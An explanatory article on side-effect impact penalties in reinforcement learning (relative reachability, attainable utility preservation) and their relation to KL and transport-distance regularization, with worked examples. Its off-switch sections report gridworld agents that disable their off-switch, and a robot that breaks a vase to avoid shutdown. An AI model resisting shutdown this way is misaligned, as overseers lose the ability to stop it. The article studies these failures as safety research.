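# Can impact penalties be written as divergence regularization from a baseline?

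## What do an impact penalty and a divergence penalty each compare?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting reward, a number that the designer assigns to what the agent does. Designers rarely include everything that matters in that number. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase on the shortest path, because the reward doesn't account for vases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem of side effects with roughly this example, which can also illustrate most of the definitions below.

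An *impact penalty* reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world, or what it can still achieve there, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. Researchers have tested these penalties mostly in small simulated grids. A *divergence penalty* reduces the agent's reward when its action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that the designer more or less trusts. Developers of large language models often use this kind when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning. On paper, both have the same form, task reward minus a coefficient times a distance from some default, which raises the question of whether one is just the other in different notation.

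### The room as a decision process

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the robot stands, whether the vase is intact), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away is worth $\gamma^t$ as much as the same reward now. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One of the actions is the no-op, ∅, which means doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

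Suppose the straight path takes three moves, the second of which breaks the vase, and the detour takes five. Arriving gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward comes with the last move, so the straight path is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the detour $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. From the starting square, stepping forward has a Q-value of 0.81, stepping aside 0.656, and doing nothing $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, since a robot that waits one step can still take the straight path. Waiting and then breaking the vase is therefore worth more than walking around it, but even breaking it without waiting is worth only 0.154 more than the detour.

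One more object will be useful. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}_t(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_t(s,a)$ equals 1 if the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. For the straight path the occupancy measure puts weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on the three moves. Multiply these by the rewards for the moves (0, 0 and 1), add up, and the value 0.81 comes back. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the whole by $1-\gamma$ so that it becomes a probability distribution, and point out that in terms of occupancies ordinary reward maximization is a linear program: the objective is a weighted sum. A fixed fine on each state and action keeps it a weighted sum.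 A fine of 1 for breaking the vase, for instance, costs the straight path 0.9.

### Deviation from a baseline

With an impact penalty, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[\, r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) \right],$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the impact weight. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for this weight; below, β belongs to the other penalty.) Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight as three separate design decisions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add the agent's world model to the list. They have a point, because nobody observes the room in which the robot stood still. The robot has to predict it.

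Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline is the room as the robot found it. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be now had the robot never acted, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the room as it would be had the robot skipped only its latest action. If a cat knocks the vase over, a penalty using the starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for it, while the other two do not. Deviation measures also vary. Relative reachability (RR) averages the loss in how easily the agent can reach states, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds up changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

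For now, let the deviation be 1 at the step that breaks the vase and 0 otherwise. The straight path is then worth $0.81 - 0.9\lambda$ and the detour 0.656, so the robot takes the detour once λ exceeds about 0.171. Krakovna and colleagues also consider an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette requires it. If the omelette gives a reward of 5 and breaking the eggs also counts as a deviation of 1, then (leaving discounting aside) the agent cooks at any λ below 5. With any λ between 0.171 and 5, the robot therefore spares the vase and the agent breaks the eggs, as the designer wanted, without the designer having to list which breakages are acceptable.

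### Divergence from a reference policy

With a divergence penalty, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[\, r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big) \right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and $D$ measures how much two probability distributions over actions differ. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the version for language models, which typically has a single step. In that step, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and $\pi_0$ is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

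The usual choice of $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it can go straight on or round. The reference policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the new policy goes straight on with probability 0.9. The probability ratios are $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.368$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A policy that always went straight on would have a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the maximum possible from this reference policy.

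The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping the same two policies gives 0.511 nats. Practitioners call $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ the reverse KL and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ the forward KL, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reverse KL as the most common "KL penalty". The reverse KL most heavily penalizes actions that the new policy favours and the reference policy almost never took. If the reference policy gives an action probability zero, the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that might take that action.

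KL belongs to a larger class. An *f-divergence* takes a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, applies it to the ratio of the two probabilities, and averages the result over the reference distribution:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}\right).$$

Wu and colleagues list the common choices of $f$. The last column applies each to the coin-tossing reference and the 0.9 policy.

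| Divergence | $f(x)$ | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $x \ln x$ | 0.368 nats |
| Forward KL | $-\ln x$ | 0.511 nats |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert x-1\rvert$ | 0.4 |
| Chi-squared | $(x-1)^2$ | 0.64 |

Total variation is the easiest of the four to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

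None of these calculations depends on which action breaks the vase. A policy that goes *round* with probability 0.9 also receives a penalty of 0.368 nats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that a KL penalty bounds how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. KL also ignores how similar two actions are. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* criticizes KL and the other f-divergences for comparing probabilities only token by token, regardless of meaning, and proposes an optimal transport distance, which accounts for similarity.

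The impact template compares states of the world, while the divergence template compares probabilities of actions. An impact penalty assigns a value to each action in each state, and the designer can in principle calculate that value before anyone has chosen a policy. The designer can't do this for a divergence penalty, because the penalty for an action depends on how often the policy takes it.

Even so, several papers on impact describe it in terms that resemble divergence regularization. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe AUP's penalty as a distance from the no-op, in a space with one coordinate for each auxiliary goal, and liken λ to the regularization parameter of supervised learning. Lindner and colleagues interpret the regularizer in Bayesian terms, as encoding prior knowledge, with λ controlling how far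 the agent may move from that prior. The reference policy in divergence-penalized fine-tuning can be described in much the same way. Lindner and colleagues also suggest measuring impact by a divergence between the outcome probabilities under the agent's actions and under the baseline's. Naiff and Goel even treat ChatGPT, a product of this kind of fine-tuning, as a case of trading value against impact, and treat its stock refusals as the no-op.

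### Weights and budgets

Both templates use a weight to set how conservative the agent is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes β as setting the penalty for each unit of movement away from the reference distribution. λ does the same for deviation from the baseline. The designer sets the weight, and the agent chooses how far to deviate given that penalty.

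The alternative is to name the amount. With a budget, the agent maximizes task reward alone, subject to a cap:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{penalty}_t \le B.$$

An MDP with such a cap is a constrained MDP. $B$ is an impact budget if the penalty is a deviation from a baseline, and a divergence budget if the penalty is a divergence, in nats when the divergence is KL. At the fork, a budget of 0.1 nats would let the robot raise the probability of either path from 0.5 to about 0.72.

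A weighted penalty and an impact budget respond differently when the reward changes. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.18, more than the 0.154 that the robot gains from the short cut, so it goes around. If the designer raises the reward for arrival from 1 to 10, the short cut gains 1.54 while the penalty stays at 0.18, so the robot breaks the vase. An impact budget of zero would protect the vase in both cases, but it would also forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a weighted penalty because a constraint is too rigid as a general criterion, though it works well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

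Choosing the weight is difficult for both kinds of penalty. Naiff and Goel note that an agent with too high an impact penalty does nothing, one with too low a penalty may do harm, and the range in between may be narrow or hard to recognize. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with KL in *ARMOR*. They took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at its best checkpoint, just before its scores on held-out problems began to fall, and continued training it with a penalty on reverse KL from that checkpoint. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also prevented further improvement. The two cases share only this trade-off, since the KL penalty was meant to prevent over-optimization rather than side effects.

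### The question in three parts

"Can impact penalties be written as divergence regularization?" runs together three questions that could have different answers.

An impact penalty can be rewritten exactly as a divergence penalty if there is a divergence $D$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$ for which λ times the expected deviation equals β times the divergence, in every state and for every policy. This is a stronger condition than having the same best policy, since two objectives can share a best policy and disagree about all the others. The weaker condition therefore needs to be treated separately.

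There is some reason to expect each impact weight λ to correspond to a divergence budget. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, a value at which the penalized problem has the same solution as a constrained one. But their constraint limits impact, so a further argument is needed to show that a given λ corresponds to a definite number of nats of divergence, and that this number in turn determines λ.

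The weights on an impact penalty and a divergence penalty can't be compared directly, because they multiply quantities in different units. Turner and colleagues use a default λ of 0.67 in their grid worlds, and this weight multiplies a change in attainable value. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a language model for reasoning, had a KL weight of 0.001 in training, and that weight multiplies a divergence measured in nats. The rewards from which the penalties are subtracted also differ, so the ratio of 670 between the weights doesn't measure the agents' relative caution.

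The question matters to designers because a KL penalty is easy to compute. It needs the probabilities that two policies give to the actions taken, but neither a no-op nor a forecast of the world without the agent. AUP needs a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, and Turner and colleagues trained for 6,000 episodes to learn 30 of them in grids of a few squares. If the rewriting is exact and the matching reference policy is easy to find, designers could get impact control from tools they already use. Otherwise, a KL penalty in the training code is no evidence that anyone has limited side effects. The choice also matters outside grid worlds, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents that edit software. A team that switches from one penalty to the other will want to know whether the settings it tuned for the first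 have any meaning for the second.

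## How do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compute a penalty?

In the room with the vase, the deviation was 1 at the step that broke it. A designer can define the deviation this way only after thinking of vases. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) compute a deviation without a list of fragile objects. Both judge a change by how it affects what the agent could do later. For example, once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer do any task that involves it.

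Both methods compare the actual state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$. The starting-state baseline uses $s_0$, the inaction baseline uses the state after $t$ consecutive no-ops from $s_0$, and the stepwise inaction baseline uses the state after one no-op from $s_{t-1}$.

A badly chosen baseline can give an agent reason to interfere with other people's actions, or to undo its own work after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues tested each of their deviation measures with all three baselines to separate faults caused by the baseline from faults caused by the measure.

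### From reachability to relative reachability

The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$ (infinite if it never arrives) and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor that needn't equal the task's $\gamma$. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three moves away has a reachability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. If the only route takes two steps, works half the time and allows no second attempt, the reachability is $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.405$.

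This is the value function of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for arriving at $y$ and nothing otherwise, so the usual recursion computes it:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z|x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad (x \neq y), \qquad R(y;y) = 1.$$

When $\gamma_r = 1$, the time taken to reach $y$ doesn't matter. An attempt counts as 1 if it reaches $y$ and 0 otherwise, so $R(x;y)$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$ under the best policy.

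The simplest deviation measure built from this is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

In a deterministic environment without discounting, the penalty is 0 for a reversible change and 1 for an irreversible one. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a change that takes two moves to undo gets a penalty of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The problem is that the penalty can't exceed 1. With the starting-state baseline, an agent that has broken one vase already gets a penalty of 1 because it can't return to the starting state, so breaking ninety-nine more doesn't increase the penalty.

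RR removes the ceiling by asking about every state, not only the baseline state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{\lvert S\rvert} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

For each state $s$, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline state and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It then sets any gains in reachability to zero and averages over all states.

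Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a world that contains two vases and has four states: both intact, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. From the intact state, the agent can reach all four. After breaking vase 1, it can reach only two (only vase 1 broken and both broken), so undiscounted RR relative to the intact state is 2/4. Breaking both vases leaves one reachable state and raises RR to 3/4, while unreachability is 1 in both cases.

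With discounting, breaking vase 1 gives a penalty of $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, or 0.475 at $\gamma_r = 0.9$. The agent can no longer reach the intact state, whose reachability was 1, or the state with only vase 2 broken, whose reachability was $\gamma_r$. It has also moved closer to the other two states, but truncation at zero prevents those gains from offsetting part of the loss.

RR also depends on which states the agent has lost, not just on how many remain. Suppose that in the baseline vase 2 is broken, while in the actual state vase 1 is. Two states are reachable from each, so the counts are equal, but RR is 1/4 because the agent can no longer reach the state where vase 1 is intact and vase 2 is broken. Krakovna and colleagues object for a similar reason to penalizing a loss of *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over future states. An agent could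 destroy one thing, gain access to another, and keep its empowerment constant.

There is another way to read the truncated difference, which comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In a deterministic world, let a goal state be $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state. Then

$$\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}).$$

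With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent can't influence $\gamma^{n'}$, so lowering the penalty is equivalent to raising $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. This minimum rewards the agent for still being able to complete a future task, but only up to how well it could have completed the task from the baseline. The agent therefore gets no credit for making a task possible that was impossible from the baseline.

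### Why unreachability fails in the Box gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small test worlds in which a performance function, hidden from the agent, scores whether the agent behaved as the designer wanted. In one of them, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right.

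*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the corner route earns a reward of 45 and the longer route 43, while their hidden scores are 35 and 43. A penalty therefore has to outweigh only a 2-point difference in reward. That paper and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still use the grid to test agents built on language models.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which stores a separate value for each state and action, for 10,000 episodes in each condition. For each penalty, they tried eight impact weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They scaled the results so that the longer route scores 1 and the corner route 0. With all three baselines, unreachability scored 0, while RR and AUP scored close to 1.

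The safe push is also irreversible. The agent can walk round the box and push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. Both pushes therefore get the maximum unreachability penalty of 1. Raising the weight increases both penalties equally, so the agent still chooses the corner for the 2 points of reward. RR gives the corner a larger penalty because it makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable, whereas a box in the open can still be moved to several places.

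*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a blog post on the RR and AUP papers, concludes that the deviation measure causes this failure and that no choice of baseline can mitigate it. The 2020 paper on future tasks supports this with a different method, a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable. With that bonus, the agent put the box in the corner in every episode, as it did without one. The bonus also failed in a harder game where the agent collects coins among movable boxes. Coins vanish when collected, so the agent loses its bonus by doing the task and then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. An agent with a reward for future tasks left the boxes movable in both games, at least when the researchers could compute that reward exactly.

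### Attainable utility preservation

Being able to reach a state is only one thing an agent might want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, let the designer supply any finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Each has its own Q-function $Q_i(s,a)$, which gives the attainable value of that auxiliary reward after action $a$. The penalty adds up the distances between these values and the values after a no-op:

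$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

The comparison with ∅ in the current state builds in the stepwise inaction baseline, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The size of auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide by a normalizer,

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

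The scaled penalty is the total change in attainable value as a fraction of what the agent could attain after waiting, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten leaves it unchanged. SCALE must be positive for the division to work, and positive auxiliary rewards guarantee this. Turner and colleagues let the designer divide by the penalty of some mild action instead.

This worked example covers a single state in which the robot has four options. There are two auxiliary goals, and the first involves the vase.

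| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary Q-values | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE | Net reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (∅) | 0 | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.80 | (10, 9) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Carry the vase aside | 0.85 | (7, 7) | 6 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Shortcut that breaks it | 1.00 | (4, 8) | 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For the shortcut, the penalty is $|4-10| + |8-10| = 8$. SCALE is $10 + 10 = 20$, so the scaled penalty is $8/20 = 0.40$ and the net reward is $1.00 - 0.40 = 0.60$. Without a penalty the robot would take the shortcut. It takes the detour at λ = 1, and at any λ between about 0.57 and 16. Below that range it takes the shortcut, and above it the robot waits. Carrying the vase aside breaks nothing but still has a scaled penalty of 0.30, because it sets each goal back by 3.

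In gridworlds, dividing by SCALE makes the net reward for reaching the goal $1 - \lambda$. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every $Q_i(s,a)$ is zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. When λ is above 1, the net reward is negative, and Turner and colleagues found that the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal.

The auxiliary goals can be random and don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This suggests that most goals become easier or harder together, since otherwise it would take an enormous number of random goals to get one that protected the box.

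*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. The researchers dropped SCALE, averaged over the auxiliary rewards instead, and found that a single auxiliary reward could be enough. In a task where new cells appear at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. Using more than two auxiliary rewards made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

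The same paper proves a bound that explains why AUP, like RR, is lenient towards reversible changes. Suppose auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k$ steps. At worst it collects nothing on the way and then has everything that $s'$ offers, so its attainable value satisfies $V(s) \ge \gamma^k V(s')$. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

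$$V(s') - V(s) \;\le\; (1-\gamma^k)\,V(s') \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent can also get back within $k$ steps, the same bound holds in the other direction. At the SafeLife discount factor of 0.97, any attainable value differs by at most 2.9 when $k = 3$. A change that the agent can't undo may alter an attainable value by up to 33.3.

### One formula for both

RR and AUP are both what Krakovna and colleagues call *value-difference measures*:

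$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

Here $x$ runs over sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty.

| Measure | Sources $x$ | $V_x$ | $w_x$ | $f(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Every state | Reachability of $x$ | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | $\max(d,0)$ |
| AUP as a plain average | Each auxiliary reward | Attainable value | $1/N$ | $\lvert d\rvert$ |
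| AUP with SCALE | Each auxiliary reward | Attainable value | $1/\text{SCALE}$ | $\lvert d\rvert$ |

Krakovna and colleagues use the plain average in their experiments, and Naiff and Goel assign the weight $1/\text{SCALE}$ to the original AUP. Even unreachability nearly fits the same form if the baseline state is the only source of value. The baseline state's reachability from itself is 1, so the difference is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Naiff and Goel point out that this resembles AUP with a single auxiliary reward, except that the reward changes whenever the baseline state does.

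AUP becomes a generalization of RR if the designer uses one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward at most once per episode. The two then differ only in $f$. Exact RR requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable beyond gridworlds, while AUP requires one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

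The general formula compares states, whereas AUP's own formula compares actions. To connect them, suppose an auxiliary reward depends only on the current state. Then $Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_i(s_a)]$, where $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, and subtracting the same expression for ∅ leaves

$$Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V_i(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_i(s_\varnothing)]\big).$$

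In a deterministic world, the two formulas therefore agree up to a factor of γ. In a stochastic world, they can differ because Q-values average over outcomes before the penalty takes the absolute difference. Suppose the weather makes an auxiliary goal worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The average is 5 after every action, so AUP's penalty is zero. A penalty that compared one actual state with one baseline state, drawn independently, would average 5 and so penalize the agent for the weather.

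Attainable value and reachability measure the best the agent *could* do for each source of value, regardless of what it will do. The scaled penalties in the worked example (0, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40) therefore don't depend on how often the robot chooses each action. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the detour and the shortcut, its expected penalty is the average of the penalties for those two actions, 0.225.

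### Penalizing losses or all changes

The remaining difference between RR and AUP is $f$, which penalizes only decreases in value in RR but also penalizes increases in AUP. This doesn't affect the worked example, since no action raises either auxiliary value above its level after waiting. It matters when doing nothing would leave the agent able to do very little, as when someone is about to switch it off.

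Suppose the robot is in that situation and will be switched off unless it acts. The auxiliary values after waiting are now (1, 1) instead of (10, 10), and everything else stays the same. The other three actions all leave both values higher, so a penalty on decreases is zero for each of them. Under that penalty, the robot takes the shortcut, breaks the vase and avoids the shutdown. With AUP's absolute differences, the penalties for the detour, for carrying the vase and for the shortcut are 17, 12 and 10. SCALE has fallen to 2, so the scaled penalties are 8.5, 6 and 5. At λ = 1, the robot waits and is switched off.

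Turner and colleagues built a gridworld to test this. Unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps, the episode ends before the agent can reach the goal, so the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in the same gridworld. The table shows what each agent did to the switch, and a dash means there is no result.

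| Baseline | Penalized changes | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Decreases | Left alone (RR, AUP) | – |
| Starting state | All | Left alone (RR, AUP) | Disabled (AUP) |
| Inaction | Decreases | Disabled (RR, AUP) | Disabled (RR) |
| Inaction | All | Left alone (RR, AUP) | Left alone (AUP) |
| Stepwise inaction | Decreases | – | Disabled (AUP) |
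| Stepwise inaction | All | – | Left alone (AUP) |

With either inaction baseline, the outcome depends entirely on $f$. An RR agent leaves the switch alone when $f$ penalizes all changes, and an AUP agent disables it when $f$ penalizes only decreases. The two teams wrote their code separately, so their agreement on the inaction baseline is more convincing. They disagree only about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents spared the switch with that baseline because disabling it is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' agent spared it only when λ was above 1.

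Turner and colleagues attribute their result to delayed effects, which are a problem for any penalty that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect this reward forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting one step is worth almost as much, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward would disable the switch on the next step. By their calculation, the penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

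The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates the action followed by a run of no-ops, simulates no-ops alone, and compares the attainable values at the end of the two runs. With rollouts to the ninth step, AUP left the switch alone. A version that learned without a model of the world, and so could only make the one-step comparison, disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing at one future step misses anything that happens later, and use a discounted average over the whole rollout:

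$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big),$$

where $I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s$. Their code for this assumes a deterministic world, and the off-switch world doesn't meet that assumption, which is why they have no stepwise results there.

The off-switch results favour penalizing all changes, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can hinder changes people want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its task. The agent should do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in the penalty on increases. An agent can build a second agent that gains power on its behalf, while the first agent's attainable values stay the same. A penalty on decreases doesn't have this loophole because a helper doesn't make up for the agent's own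 lost abilities.

Penalizing all changes also fails to protect the vase when the robot is about to be switched off. The detour now has the largest penalty of the three, because it preserves the most ability compared with a robot that has been shut down. The shortcut has the smallest penalty and the highest task reward. The robot therefore waits if λ is above 0.2 and breaks the vase if λ is below 0.2, so no value of λ makes it take the detour.

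Designers still choose differently. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with an average over negative changes only, on the grounds that only harmful effects should be penalized. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives off-switch access its own utility function rather than relying on the choice of $f$ to preserve it. That utility function and a separate AUP-style penalty both rank strictly above the task reward.

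## Can the penalty be rewritten exactly as a distance from doing nothing?

In every state and for every policy, AUP's expected penalty equals an optimal transport distance between that policy and a reference policy that always does nothing. No f-divergence, including KL, has this property unless all actions other than the no-op have the same penalty.

### Moving probability onto the no-op

An optimal transport distance starts from a cost $c(a,b)$ for moving one unit of probability from action $a$ to action $b$. It is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other. Such a plan, or *coupling*, is a table $\mu(a,b)$ of how much probability moves from $a$ to $b$. Its rows must add up to the first distribution and its columns to the second:

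$$W_c(\pi, \pi_0) = \min_{\mu} \sum_{a,b} \mu(a,b)\, c(a,b).$$

Finding the optimal coupling generally means solving a linear program. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* describes this as intractable for distributions over many outcomes and uses an approximation for language models.

When the reference policy is a certain no-op, written $\delta_\varnothing$, there is nothing to search for. All the probability has to end up on ∅, so the only possible coupling moves the whole of $\pi(a|s)$ from each action $a$ to ∅. Therefore

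$$W_{c}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \delta_\varnothing\big) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, c(a,\varnothing).$$

Now let the cost between two actions be their scaled difference in attainable value,

$$c_s(a,b) = \frac{1}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \sum_{i=1}^N \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,b) \big|.$$

Then $c_s(a,\varnothing)$ is exactly PENALTY divided by SCALE, and the transport distance is AUP's expected penalty. The robot that tosses a coin between the detour and the shortcut has a distance of $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.225$ from doing nothing, as before.

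Summed over time steps, AUP's objective is the divergence template with $D = W_{c_s}$, $\pi_0 = \delta_\varnothing$ and $\beta = \lambda$. The two objectives give every policy the same total, so they rank all policies the same way. The same argument works for inaction rollouts if we replace the Q-values with the attainable values at the ends of the rollouts.

The same result holds for many other penalties, because the proof uses almost nothing about AUP. A designer could give each action any penalty $k(a) \ge 0$, with no penalty for ∅, and set the transport cost between two different actions at $k(a) + k(b)$, as if every route passed through the no-op. The expected penalty is then a transport distance from doing nothing, even if it penalizes something arbitrary, such as turning left. Whether such a distance measures impact depends entirely on the transport cost.

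AUP's own cost is more informative than this because it also compares actions with each other. In the four-action example, the shortcut is 0.35 from the detour but only 0.20 from carrying the vase aside. These distances matter only when the reference policy has some chance of choosing an action other than the no-op.

Writing the penalty as a distance doesn't reduce the computation AUP needs. The distance is a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities, and the weights change from state to state and depend on auxiliary Q-functions that the designer still has to learn. AUP also still behaves differently from KL regularization. Because the sum is linear, some deterministic policy is always optimal. At λ = 1 the robot takes the detour every time, whereas an agent with a KL penalty usually chooses at random among several actions.

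Two different actions can also have a distance of zero. If the first auxiliary goal in the example were the only one, waiting and taking the detour would both have a Q-value of 10, so the distance between them would be zero. A zero penalty means that the agent's actions left every auxiliary value as waiting would have left it, but the agent may still have done something. This is useful when the action is harmless, but an action that ruins something no auxiliary goal depends on also has a distance of zero from waiting.

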